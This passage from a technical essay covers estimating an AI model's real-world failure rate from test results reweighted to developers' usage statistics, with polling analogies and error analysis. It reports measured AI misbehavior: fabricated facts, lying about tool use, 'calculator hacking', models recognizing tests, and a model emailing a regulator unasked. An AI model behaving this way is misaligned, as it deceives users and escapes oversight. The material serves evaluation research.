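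OpenAI's guide includes the full text of its classifier prompts, so an evaluator can reuse them. To reproduce the labels, the evaluator would also need to match the other settings, which OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes for the first release. The classifier was gpt-5-mini, it saw up to ten earlier messages from the conversation, and the software cut each message off at 5,000 characters. An evaluator who gave a different model the whole conversation could get different labels. Anthropic switched its classifier from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 between two reports, and notes that different models can produce different labels, though the effects tend to be modest.

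The unit of counting also has to match. Anthropic's consumer figures count conversations, while OpenAI's count messages. Suppose that in the running example the developer's 20% for long conversations is a share of conversations, and that long conversations have ten user messages each and short ones have two. Long conversations would then contain (0.2 × 10) / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2) = 56% of all messages. If tool use were unrelated to length, the failure rate per message would be 6.0%. An evaluator who read the 20% as a share of messages would report 3.84%, even though every published figure was correct.

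The classifier doesn't have to be accurate, as the crude keyword rules in the Mandoline test showed. But its errors cancel only if it makes the same mistakes on test prompts as on real messages, and the two can look quite different.

Purpose labels are especially doubtful, because a test prompt has no user and so no purpose. A classifier would probably label an exam-style question as coursework. Williams and colleagues saw the reverse mistake in GPT-5.2, which wrongly identified real conversations as tests mostly when users were seeking help with school assignments or trying out the model's abilities. If an evaluator filled the 12% coursework share with benchmark questions, those questions would stand in for everything students ask, including requests to explain a lecture or fix a half-written essay.

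The accuracy of OpenAI's topic labels is also uncertain. The company compared them with human labels on WildChat conversations. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical blog post about the original study, points out that this check used only 149 conversations and that the human labelers often disagreed with one another. The sample averages about six conversations for each of the 24 topics. An evaluator can at least check whether the labels affect the estimate by labeling the test set with two different models and comparing the resulting estimates.

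### Replaying real conversations

A benchmark question can have the right label and still be unlike what users ask, so the evaluator also needs prompts that resemble real use. Williams and colleagues took their prompts from ChatGPT's logs. To forecast a newer model's misbehavior, they cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, had the newer model reply, and used an AI grader to check the reply.

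They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 from GPT-5.4's deployment and about 200,000 from each of three earlier models in the series. They left out business accounts, the API, Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

The main test covered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior by GPT-5.4. Eleven were types of harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts. The researchers finalized these forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the outcomes. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. The table shows seven of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses.

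| Misbehavior | Forecast | Actual rate | Previous model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |
| Violence | 11.5 | 13.7 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates across 60 combinations of model and misbehavior. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a forecast of 10 cases, the actual number would typically be about 7 or 15.

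The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehavior are over a hundred times as common as others in any model. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation is 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the assumption that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. The forecasts were closer than GPT-5.2's rates in only 11 of the 20 categories, and they were no better on the researchers' main measure of accuracy.

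Replaying conversations helped more where behavior had changed. In eight of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast was closer to the actual new rate than the old rate was. Williams and colleagues also compared the method with OpenAI's usual test, a set of real prompts that had caused trouble before. Across the three newer models, replaying correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in harmful content, compared with seven for the usual test. These results are some of the best evidence for using a representative set of prompts.

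### WildChat as a public pool

An outside evaluator can't replay ChatGPT's private logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public set of conversations collected between April 2023 and May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The estimated rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations.

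The researchers drew the WildChat conversations at random and did not reweight them, so the factor of 2.44 is the error of an unweighted public pool, which an evaluator would be trying to reduce. The factor of 1.75 gives a rough idea of how much lower the error could be with a more up-to-date mix. The study doesn't show how much of the gap reweighting would close, because that depends on whether the differences between old and new conversations show up in the published categories.

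Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested five models in a companion article, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, and looked more closely at where WildChat falls short. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. About 67% of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Weights could easily correct the share of greetings, because OpenAI's classifier has a label for them.

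Reweighting could help much less with agentic use. For the six kinds of misbehavior that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to tool use, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains few conversations that resemble long agent sessions, so the support condition fails for much of today's use. Some tool-related failures still appeared, because a newer model may use a tool when answering an old prompt. For example, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking occurred at a similar rate on WildChat and in deployment.

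Outside evaluators also see less of each response. OpenAI's graders could read the model's private reasoning, which often shows whether a false statement was deliberate. Williams and colleagues found that the average WildChat error for misaligned behavior rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 without that reasoning, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

An evaluator could test reweighting with mostly public material. They could label WildChat conversations with OpenAI's published prompts, weight them to match ChatGPT's topic shares for March 2026, and replay them with GPT-5.4. They could then check whether weighting brought the rates closer to those Williams and colleagues measured that month. The comparison would be imperfect because the topic shares cover every ChatGPT model, while the measured rates cover only GPT-5.4 in its reasoning mode. The evaluator's grader would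 also have to apply the same standards as OpenAI's.

### Errors that weights can't repair

Williams and colleagues' replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations makes it possible to split the forecast error into two factors. Call the rate of misbehavior in that replay the self-replay rate. Then

forecast / actual rate = (forecast / self-replay rate) × (self-replay rate / actual rate).

The first factor compares two sets of conversations in the same test environment, so it measures the error from the mix. The second compares the test environment with production on the same mix. Reweighting can change only the first. If one error raises the forecast and the other lowers it, they partly cancel, and a better mix can make the forecast worse.

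For calculator hacking, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 21. The mix accounted for a factor of at most 2.5, so the environment must have accounted for a factor of at least 8. No choice of weights would have brought the forecast near the actual rate.

The researchers later tried to reproduce the environment in a harder setting, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would be dangerous, so they had another language model imitate the tools' replies. They then used a third model to distinguish the imitation from the real session. It was wrong 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, once the imitating model had the tool results from the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only access to network services. An outside evaluator would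 need the developer to supply most of these.

### Rare failures

Most of the misbehavior in this study is too rare for an ordinary test set to detect. At a rate of 10 per 100,000, a test set with an effective sample size of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of containing even one failure. If the evaluator sees none, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3 / 1,000, or 300 per 100,000, which is 30 times the true rate. The running example has an effective sample size of 634, so it would be less likely to contain a failure and its upper limit would be higher.

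Only five of GPT-5.4's 20 kinds of misbehavior occurred more than 100 times per 100,000 responses. For the other 15, an evaluation set with an effective sample size of 1,000 would contain an average of less than one failure of each kind. If a kind of failure occurs 10 times per 100,000 responses, the evaluator needs an effective sample size of about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

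A larger pool makes it possible to detect rarer failures, but there is still a limit. With 100,000 WildChat conversations, a failure has to occur about three times per 100,000 responses to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size, to about 63,000 if the weights are as uneven as in the running example. OpenAI has many more conversations to draw on, but it doesn't expect its own method to measure behavior rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

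Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling prompts that are likely to cause misbehavior, then correcting for the skewed sample. Reweighting is one way to make that correction. Suppose a failure occurs only in one type of request, which makes up 0.1% of deployment, and the model fails 10% of those requests. The overall rate is then 10 per 100,000 requests. An evaluator who tested 1,000 such requests would see about 100 failures and could estimate the overall rate to within about 10% (one standard error).

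This works only if the evaluator knows the 0.1% figure. OpenAI's seven topic groups are far too broad to provide it. Anthropic's task shares go down to 0.0015%, but they cover the tasks of ordinary occupations, which don't include asking a chatbot for extremist propaganda. To support this kind of test, a developer would have to publish shares for the risky categories. Even then, the estimate would miss failures outside the chosen type.

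### Models that recognize tests

Another advantage of replaying real conversations is that the model is less likely to recognize the test. GPT-5.2 recognized traditional tests almost every time, but it labeled only 5.12% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.38% for real ones.

An evaluator could try to correct a traditional test set by treating "looks like a test" as a feature and reweighting so that prompts with that feature carry 5.38% of the weight. Suppose 990 of 1,000 prompts look like tests and 10 do not. Those 10 would need 94.6% of the weight, and the effective sample size would be about 11. The only practical remedy is to collect more natural prompts.

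Making artificial tests more natural is difficult. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to do this with Petri, a tool in which one AI model probes another by playing the user and the tools. They showed the tested model a Petri transcript and a real one, and asked which was more realistic. The four models picked the Petri transcript between 1% and 14% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. The researchers then had the probing model draft several versions of each message and revise them with feedback from the tested model, which raised the range to between 6% and 26%. Placing the tested model in a real coding harness raised the rate in coding tests from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but left the other models at 3% or less.

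The bias from recognition can also make a model look worse. With the more realistic messages, three of the four models behaved worse, but GPT-5.5 behaved better. Ahlqvist and colleagues trace much of GPT-5.5's earlier bad behavior to contrived scenarios that pushed it into drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. The realistic versions rarely created that situation. An evaluator who relies on artificial prompts could therefore overestimate a model's failure rate as well as underestimate it.

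## What can be concluded when the statistics are incomplete?

When the developer's statistics are accurate but too few to determine the deployment score, an evaluator can still calculate the highest and lowest values the score could have. Entropy balancing gives one value between those limits, but the shared statistics don't make that value more likely than nearby values.

In the running example, many sets of weights match the developer's two figures, and j, the share of inputs with both features, can be anywhere from 0% to 20%. Entropy balancing gives the set where j is 6%. Suppose three quarters of long conversations involve tools, so the true j is 15%. The deployment failure rate is then 3% + 14% × 0.15 = 5.1%, but entropy balancing still gives 3.84%, about a quarter too low.

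### The identified range

The *identified range* contains every value of the deployment score that is consistent with the evaluation results and the shared statistics. To find its ends, the evaluator treats the deployment share q(x) of each kind of input as unknown. The evaluator then maximizes, and afterwards minimizes,

Σ q(x) m(x)

subject to q(x) ≥ 0, Σ q(x) = 1 and Σ q(x) f(x) = t.

The score and the conditions are linear in the unknown shares, so this is a *linear program*, which standard software solves quickly. The table shows the two solutions for the running example, with the entropy balancing solution and the assumed true population between them.

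| Population | Neither | Tools only | Long only | Both | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Entropy balancing | 56% | 24% | 14% | 6% | 3.84% |
| True | 65% | 15% | 5% | 15% | 5.1% |
| Highest | 70% | 10% | 0% | 20% | 5.8% |

The identified range is therefore 3.0% to 5.8%. It depends on the failure rate for each kind of prompt but not on how many prompts of each kind the evaluator collected. Entropy balancing gave 5.2% instead of 3.84% with the set of 400, 100, 100 and 400 prompts, but the range would be the same.

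The unknowns have to be the shares of whole kinds of input, not the weights of single prompts. El-Hay and Yanover suggest in an appendix that the highest weighted loss over all sets of individual weights that match the statistics could serve as an upper bound. In the running example, that bound would be 100%, because every kind of prompt includes some failures, and those failures could take all of that kind's weight. Covariate shift rules out such weights because it implies that prompts with the same features should count equally.

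You can also check the upper end of the range without solving the program. If a linear function of the features is at least as high as the failure rate for every kind of prompt, the true failure rate can't exceed that function's average over the deployment population, which depends only on the shared statistics. In the example, the function 2% + 2% for tools + 16% for long conversations meets this condition, and its average is 2% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.2 × 16% = 5.8%. Similarly, the average of a linear function that is never higher than the failure rate gives a lower bound. If the score is exactly linear in the features, the same function gives both bounds and the range shrinks to a point.

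Extra figures narrow the range, and the evaluator can calculate in advance how much each would help. If the developer added that at least half of long conversations involve tools, j would be at least 10% and the range would be 4.4% to 5.8%. If it said that j was between 10% and 15%, the range would be 4.4% to 5.1%. Developers often disclose overlapping tables instead, such as one of topic by country and another of topic by purpose. *Generalized Optimal Transport* (Voronin, 2025) shows how to compute the narrowest justified bounds from any collection of these tables, including tables for continuous quantities such as prompt length. The method also accepts structural assumptions, such as two features being independent within each topic.

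The failure rates come from a finite test, so both ends of the range have sampling error. The standard errors are about 0.6 points at the bottom and 0.8 at the top, and allowing for them widens the range to roughly 1.8% to 7.4%. Testing more prompts would shrink the sampling margins but not the 2.8 points between the original ends. *Partial identification via conditional linear programs* (2025) offers two ways to estimate such bounds from noisy inputs. One corrects the bias in the linear program's solution, and the other replaces the program with a smoother approximation that includes an entropy term.

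The range becomes less useful as the number of features grows. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 kinds of prompt, about one for each prompt in the example, and a failure rate based on one prompt is either 0% or 100%. The evaluator would first have to fit a model of the failure rates, and the range would then depend on that model. The ends of the range can also come from populations with very few kinds of prompt. With K shared statistics, a linear program always has an optimal solution that uses at most K + 1 kinds, so with 20 statistics the highest failure rate could come from a population with only 21 kinds. Real traffic is more varied, which is a reason to look for a principled choice inside the range.

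### The case for the maximum-entropy answer

The four kinds of prompt are equally common in the running example's evaluation set, so entropy balancing chooses the population with the highest *entropy*, −Σ q(x) log q(x), among all those that match the statistics. The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued for this choice as a general principle. He reasoned that the maximum-entropy distribution assumes nothing beyond the known facts, and that any other choice would add information that nobody has. For example, setting j to 15% would assume that tool use and long conversations go together, and the developer's figures contain no evidence that they do.

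A counting argument supports the principle. Of all the ways to label 1,000 inputs so that exactly 300 involve tools and 200 belong to long conversations, about 95% give both labels to between 49 and 71 inputs, which puts j close to 6%. But the argument treats every labeling as equally likely, which already assumes that the two features are unrelated. People use search and code tools for large tasks, which take many turns. An evaluator who knows this has reason to expect a higher j, even without a figure for it.

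Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, note that the usual justifications for the maximum-entropy principle have often been unclear or disputed, and justify it with a game instead. A decision maker announces a probability q(x) for each kind of input x. An opponent, called Nature, then chooses any population that matches the statistics and draws an input from it. The decision maker loses −log q(x), called the *log loss*, which is large when q(x) is low. Announcing the maximum-entropy distribution minimizes the worst-case expected loss.

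The proof is short when the statistics are averages. The logarithm of the maximum-entropy distribution is a constant plus a linear function of the features, so its expected loss depends only on the averages of those features, which are fixed. In the running example, the expected loss is 1.111 whether j is 0%, 15% or 20%. Any other announcement would have an expected loss above 1.111 if the true population were the maximum-entropy one, so no announcement has a better worst case. The result extends to relative entropy, which covers evaluation sets with unequal groups.

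This argument would be decisive for someone whose losses were logarithmic, as they are in data compression and some kinds of gambling. But an evaluator's losses come from misstating a failure rate. Reporting the middle of the range, 4.4%, minimizes the largest possible error in that rate. That figure can be wrong by at most 1.4 points, while the entropy balancing estimate can be wrong by almost 2. For an evaluator who thinks understating the rate is twice as bad as overstating it, the best figure is about 4.9%.

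Grünwald and Dawid extend their theorem to other loss functions, each with its own version of entropy. If the decision maker in the game is scored with a squared penalty (the Brier score) instead of a logarithmic one, the safest announcement has a j of zero. This is the chi-squared solution, and its estimate of 3.0% is the lowest in the range. The same cautious reasoning therefore supports 3.0%, 3.84% or 4.4%, depending on the loss. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether anyone should use the principle, and they warn that worst-case reasoning has its own problems and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating.

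El-Hay and Yanover's proximity assumption is that deployment resembles the matching population closest to the sample. This is a claim about the world, not an appeal to ignorance or caution. It has some basis in medicine, because the same diseases tend to produce the same associations between symptoms in different hospitals. In the running example, somebody chose to put 250 prompts of each kind in the evaluation set, and that choice has no bearing on how users combine tools with long conversations. The assumption would be more reasonable for a pool of real conversations such as WildChat, to the extent that its users resemble current ones.

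### Limiting the distance from the entropy solution

As a compromise, the evaluator can limit how far the population q differs from the entropy balancing solution by adding a condition to the linear program that the relative entropy between the two is at most r. The problem is then no longer linear, but it is still easy to solve. At the upper end, the weights are the entropy balancing weights multiplied by an exponential factor that rises with the failure rate, then adjusted to keep the statistics matched.

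For each limit, the last column of the table shows how many times higher the odds of tool use could be in long conversations than in short ones.

| Limit r | Joint share j | Failure rate | Highest odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 3.84% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 3.5% to 8.7% | 3.5% to 4.2% | 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.9% to 12.0% | 3.1% to 4.7% | 5.2 |
| 0.10 | 0% to 14.5% | 3.0% to 5.0% | 11 |
| 0.31 | 0% to 20% | 3.0% to 5.8% | No limit |

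The assumed true population has an odds ratio of 13 and lies at a distance of 0.112. An evaluator who chose a maximum distance of 0.10 would have reported a range of 3.0% to 5.0%, which just misses the true rate of 5.1%.

The developer's figures can't help the evaluator choose r. Grünwald and Dawid describe a property of relative entropy that resembles the Pythagorean theorem. For any population that matches the statistics, its distance from the evaluation set equals the distance from the evaluation set to the entropy balancing solution plus the distance from that solution to the population. For the true population, these two distances are 0.275 and 0.112, for a total of 0.387. The evaluator can compute the first distance but knows nothing about the second, which isn't necessarily small when the first is.

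Working backwards from a decision is often easier. Suppose a failure rate above 5% would be unacceptable. The rate exceeds 5% only if j is above 14.3%, which means tools appear in more than 71% of long conversations and fewer than 20% of short ones. People who know the product can judge whether that is plausible much more easily than whether 0.095 is a reasonable relative entropy.

El-Hay and Yanover propose a related bound that uses a penalty instead of a limit. It maximizes

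Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ − c × D(w),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on item i, D(w) is the divergence from equal weights and c is a number the evaluator chooses. A larger c gives a tighter bound and less confidence that the bound holds. Their weights belong to individual items, so a failed prompt can receive more weight than a successful one with the same features. The bound therefore leaves some room for violations of covariate shift.

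### Features that nobody recorded

The linear program covers only mixtures of the kinds of prompt that the evaluator can tell apart. Suppose that 50 of the 250 prompts with both features also include an uploaded file, that no other prompts do, and that the evaluator didn't record this. The model fails 30 of those 50 prompts and 20 of the other 200, which is still 20% overall. In deployment, 60% of the inputs with both features include a file, so the failure rate across all inputs with both features is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%. If j is 15%, the deployment failure rate is 8.1%, well above the range of 3.0% to 5.8%.

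Labeling which prompts include files would help even if the developer published nothing about files. The evaluator could treat inputs with files as a fifth kind. The range would then be 3.0% to 13.8%, which is much less informative but would include the true rate.

Hartman and Huang (2022) address both situations in *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights*. When a survey recorded a feature but nobody knows its share of the population, they assume a share, recompute the weights to match it as well, and repeat this across all plausible shares. They tried this on a poll of 770 Michigan voters before the 2020 presidential election. After weighting, 67% of respondents said they were following the election very closely, and pollsters suspect such people are more likely to answer surveys. Varying the assumed share from 0% to 100% hardly changed the estimated lead.

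For a feature that nobody recorded, they start from the weights w that the researcher used and the ideal weights w* that would also account for the missing feature, both scaled to average one. The error in the weights is w − w*, and the resulting bias is

bias = ρ × √[var(y) × var(w) × R² / (1 − R²)].

R² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the ideal weights, so it is large when the missing feature is badly out of balance. ρ is the correlation between the error and the outcome. If either R² or ρ is zero, leaving the feature out does not bias the estimate. The researcher can calculate both variances under the root and has to guess only R² and ρ.

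In the running example, the square root of var(y) × var(w) is about 0.20, or 20 percentage points. We can test the formula on the missing joint share. If the true j is 15%, R² is 0.15 and ρ is −0.13, so the formula gives a bias of −1.1 points, while the actual bias is −1.26 points. They differ because the formula assumes that the error in the weights is uncorrelated with the weights, which entropy balancing doesn't guarantee.

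Hartman and Huang summarize the result in a *robustness value* between 0 and 1, which is the share of the variation in each of the ideal weights and the outcome that the error would have to explain to change the conclusion. In the Michigan poll, Joe Biden's weighted lead was 4.57 points, and an error that explained 11% of the variation in each would have erased it. For a North Carolina poll that put Biden 0.37 points behind, 1% would have been enough to change the predicted winner. In the running example, an error that explained 5.6% of each could hide a true failure rate of 5%.

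Few people can judge intuitively whether 5.6% is a lot, so Hartman and Huang suggest leaving out each known feature in turn to see how far the estimate moves. In Michigan, a missing feature would have needed more than twice the influence of party identification to change the predicted winner. In North Carolina, about 30% of party identification's influence would have been enough. In the running example, an evaluator who ignored conversation length would get 5.7% instead of 3.84%, a change of 1.86 points. An unrecorded feature with about 60% of the influence of conversation length could therefore hide a failure rate of 5%, if it moved the estimate in the opposite direction.

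This comparison can also make an estimate look robust when it isn't, because leaving out the recorded features changes little if they have little to do with failure. Hartman and Huang set no threshold for an acceptable value and say the method depends on knowing the subject well. They had decades of research on what predicts a vote, but evaluators have much less research to draw on when they try to list what makes a language model fail.

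Another approach limits the weights without describing the missing feature. Tudball, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias*, assume only that each person's chance of entering the sample lies between two limits. They find the highest and lowest weighted averages that those limits allow, then narrow the interval with known facts such as population averages. They build on earlier bounds, which they found were often implausibly wide. Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta (2017), in *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean under unknown probabilities of sample selection*, narrow those bounds by assuming that the distribution of outcomes has a regular shape, such as a symmetric one. That assumption could help with graded scores but not with pass/fail results.

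An evaluator could apply the same idea within each kind of prompt. Suppose an unrecorded feature could at most double or halve the odds of failure for any kind of prompt. The 20% failure rate for prompts with both features could then be anywhere from 11.1% to 33.3%, and the overall range would widen from 3.0%–5.8% to 1.5%–10.2%. That range would include the 8.1% from the example with uploaded files, even though the odds of failure for that kind of input more than doubled in that example.

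### The 2016 state polls

Leaving a feature out of the weighting can bias an estimate. In 2016, American polls overstated support for Hillary Clinton in several states that decided the presidential election. *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2023) reports the findings of an American Association for Public Opinion Research committee, which checked each pollster's last poll in the final two weeks of the campaign. People with more education were more likely both to answer polls and to support Clinton, but many state polls didn't weight by education.

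| Polls | Share that weighted by education | Number of polls |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 18% | 11 |
| Wisconsin | 27% | 11 |
| North Carolina | 29% | 14 |
| Florida | 31% | 16 |
| Pennsylvania | 33% | 18 |
| Ohio | 36% | 11 |
| National | 52% | 21 |

These shares could be slightly too low, because the committee counted polls that didn't disclose their methods as not weighting by education.

Two university pollsters later recomputed their results with education added to the weights. The University of New Hampshire's final poll had shown Clinton ahead by 11 points in a state she won by 0.4, and the recomputed result was a tie. Michigan State University's poll had shown her ahead by 17 points in a state she lost by 0.2, and the correction reduced her lead to 10. Most of the Michigan interviews took place before mid-October, so that poll also missed a late shift toward Donald Trump.

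The New Hampshire pollster had left education out of its weights for years without harm. In 2012, the most and least educated voters both strongly favored Barack Obama, so having too many respondents with postgraduate degrees made up for having too few without a college education. In 2016 the two groups voted very differently, and the same weights produced a large error. An evaluator could run into the same problem when a new model replaces an old one. If the old model handled short and long prompts equally well, leaving prompt length out of the weights did no harm, but the new model may handle one kind better than the other.

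Education doesn't explain everything that went wrong. Kennedy and colleagues also found strong evidence that some voters decided late. About 13% of Wisconsin voters made up their minds in the final week, and they favored Trump by nearly 30 points. Among five online pollsters, the three that weighted by education were no more accurate than the two that didn't. The committee couldn't obtain individual responses from the automated telephone polls, which were common in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. About half of the pollsters who ran them in those states apparently hadn't asked about education, so they couldn't have corrected for it afterwards. Evaluators have an advantage over these pollsters because they can label old prompts for a new feature, as long as they have kept the full text.

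Most pollsters had fixed this omission by the 2020 presidential election. Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues (2022), in *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling*, found that 92% of the state presidential polls that described their adjustments accounted for education. The state polls still overstated Biden's margin by an average of 4.3 points, and the error in the national polls was the largest in 40 years. Weighting by party or past vote didn't remove these errors. One possible explanation is that the Republicans who answered polls were less loyal to Trump than those who didn't. If so, weighting by party couldn't correct the error, just as weighting by tools and conversation length couldn't correct for the uploaded files. The task force couldn't confirm the explanation because nobody knows how the people who didn't respond voted.

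The average polling error across all types of race fell from 5.3 points in 2020 to 3.3 in 2024, according to AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025). But the polls overstated Democratic support for the third presidential election in a row. Many pollsters had begun to use how people voted in the previous election, which predicts their next vote very well. AAPOR concludes that this information could reduce errors considerably, but only if pollsters measure it accurately and allow for changes in who turns out.

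## How do mistakes in self-reported statistics carry into the estimate?

The identified range assumes that the developer's figures are correct. If one of them is wrong by accident, the estimate moves by roughly the error times the rate at which the score changes with the feature it describes in the weighted evaluation set. The evaluator can calculate this rate from the test results, and so can tell in advance which figures need to be accurate.

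### The slope rule

The rule follows from the exponential formula for the weights. A small increase in a multiplier changes each weight wᵢ in proportion to wᵢ(fᵢ − t). The weighted averages of the features then change at a rate given by V, the features' weighted covariance matrix. The estimate changes at a rate given by c, the list of weighted covariances between each feature and the score. Combining the two gives

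change in estimate ≈ ω·(error in t), where ω = V⁻¹c.

V⁻¹c is also the formula for the coefficients in a weighted linear regression of the score on the features.

In the running example's weighted set, the model fails 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 20% = 8.8% of prompts in long conversations and 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 4% = 2.6% of the others. The slope for long conversations is therefore 6.2 percentage points, which is how much the estimate would rise if their share went from 0% to 100%. The slope for tools is 4.8 points. If the developer reports 10% for long conversations when the true share is 20%, the estimate falls by 0.1 × 6.2 = 0.62 points, from 3.84% to 3.22%.

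The rule happens to be exact here, but it becomes approximate when both figures are wrong, because the scores are not linear. If the developer also reported 20% for tools instead of 30%, the rule would give 2.74%, while recomputing the weights would give 2.88%.

The slope depends on the model as well as the feature. A model that handled long conversations as well as short ones would have a slope of zero, so the wrong figure would not affect its estimate. One mistake can therefore change the ranking of two models that the evaluator scored on identical prompts.

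Nothing in the weights reveals the mistake. With the wrong figure, long conversations make up exactly 10% of the weighted set, so the remaining gap from the reported figure is zero, as it would be if the reported figure were right. The effective sample size falls from 634 to 526, but that would also happen if users really had few long conversations. A mistake in the other direction can make the diagnostics look better. If the developer reported 50%, which is the share in the evaluation set, the effective sample size would rise to 862 and the estimate would be 5.7%.

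### Sampling error in the developer's figures

Developers usually calculate usage figures from a sample of inputs, so the figures vary a little from one sample to the next. Sheng and colleagues prove that the variance of the entropy balancing estimate in large samples is the sum of two terms:

variance ≈ A/n + (ω·Cω)/m.

Here n is the number of test items, m is the number of inputs in the developer's sample, and C is the covariance matrix of the shared features in deployment. A is the variance of the product of an item's relative weight and its residual, which is the part of its score that the weighted regression doesn't predict. The second term applies the slope rule to the random sampling error in the developer's statistics. That error has covariance C/m, and the slopes convert it into variance in the estimate.

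The usual standard error treats the developer's figures as exact, which drops the second term, so it is too small. How much this matters depends on m. If the developer sampled 1,000 inputs and the two features are unrelated in deployment, the second term is

(4.8² × 0.21 + 6.2² × 0.16) / 1,000 = 0.011,

in squared percentage points. This raises the standard error only from 0.62 to 0.63 points. A sample of 100 inputs would raise it to 0.71. With the 100,000 messages a month that OpenAI classifies, sampling would add next to nothing. But an evaluator can't compensate for a small developer sample by running more tests. With 100,000 test prompts, the first term would contribute a standard error of 0.06 points, and a developer sample of 1,000 would contribute 0.10.

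The evaluator can't see C, so Sheng and colleagues estimate it from the weighted evaluation set, and the developer only has to disclose m. This works if the shift is log-linear. If 15% of deployment inputs have both features instead of 6%, the two sampling errors tend to go in the same direction, and the second term is about 50% larger than the evaluator would calculate.

Survey statisticians meet the same problem when they calibrate one survey to totals from another. *Sampling Weight Calibration with Estimated Control Totals* (Dever, 2008) simulated it with records from the US National Health Interview Survey. Each simulated survey included 1,000 people from a list that left out up to half of some age groups, and Dever weighted their answers to match estimated totals for 16 age and sex groups. The table shows the results for the number of people without health insurance. The first column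 gives the size of the survey that supplied the totals, relative to the survey being weighted.

| Relative size | Variance error, usual formula | Variance error, corrected formula | Coverage of 95% intervals, usual | Coverage, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −50.3% | −4.5% | 83.5% | 95.6% |
| 1.2 | −23.0% | −4.5% | 91.7% | 94.4% |
| 6.0 | −10.7% | −6.1% | 93.7% | 94.2% |
| 21.7 | −9.2% | −7.7% | 93.6% | 94.0% |

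*A comparison of variance estimators for poststratification to estimated control totals* (Dever and Valliant, 2010) also concludes that the usual formulas can seriously understate the variance. The corrected formula needs the covariances between the totals as well as their variances. When Dever used a method that ignored the covariances, the estimated variance was still 36.7% too low in the first row. If a developer publishes a margin of error for each share but not how the errors vary together, the evaluator has to leave out the covariances too.

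Calibrating to imprecise totals still improved the estimate considerably. Before calibration, gaps in the list made the estimated number of uninsured people 38% too low. Afterwards, the average error was at most 2%.

### Noise added for privacy

The random noise that developers such as OpenAI add for privacy also carries into the estimate. *Causal Inference with Corrupted Data* (2021) gives a rule for averages over the people in an area. If each person's entries lie between 0 and 1, the noise follows a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked bell shape) with scale

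(2/ε) × (number of statistics / number of people).

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 times the scale.

Suppose the developer publishes two shares from the records of 1,000 people, with ε equal to 1. The noise in each share then has a standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points, which the slopes reduce to 0.04 points in the estimate. If the developer published 100 shares from the same records, the standard deviation of the noise in each share would be 28 points, and the two figures in the running example would be useless. With 100 shares from a million people, it would be 0.03 points. Requesting more detail narrows the identified range, but it also adds a lot of noise to each share when the developer's sample is small.

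Noise added for privacy is the easiest kind of error to allow for, because a developer can publish the size of the noise without weakening the privacy protection. The evaluator multiplies each statistic's noise variance by the square of the estimate's slope with respect to that statistic, then adds the results to the variance of the estimate. The noise also averages out over several releases if the developer draws new noise for each one.

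### Classifier mistakes

Errors that lean in one direction don't average out, however large the developer's sample is. Classifiers are a common source. Suppose an AI classifier decides from an excerpt whether a message belongs to a long conversation. It recognizes a fraction s of the messages from long conversations (its *sensitivity*) and wrongly labels a fraction f of the others as long (its *false-positive rate*). Then

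reported share = s × true share + f × (1 − true share),

and so

true share = (reported share − f) / (s − f).

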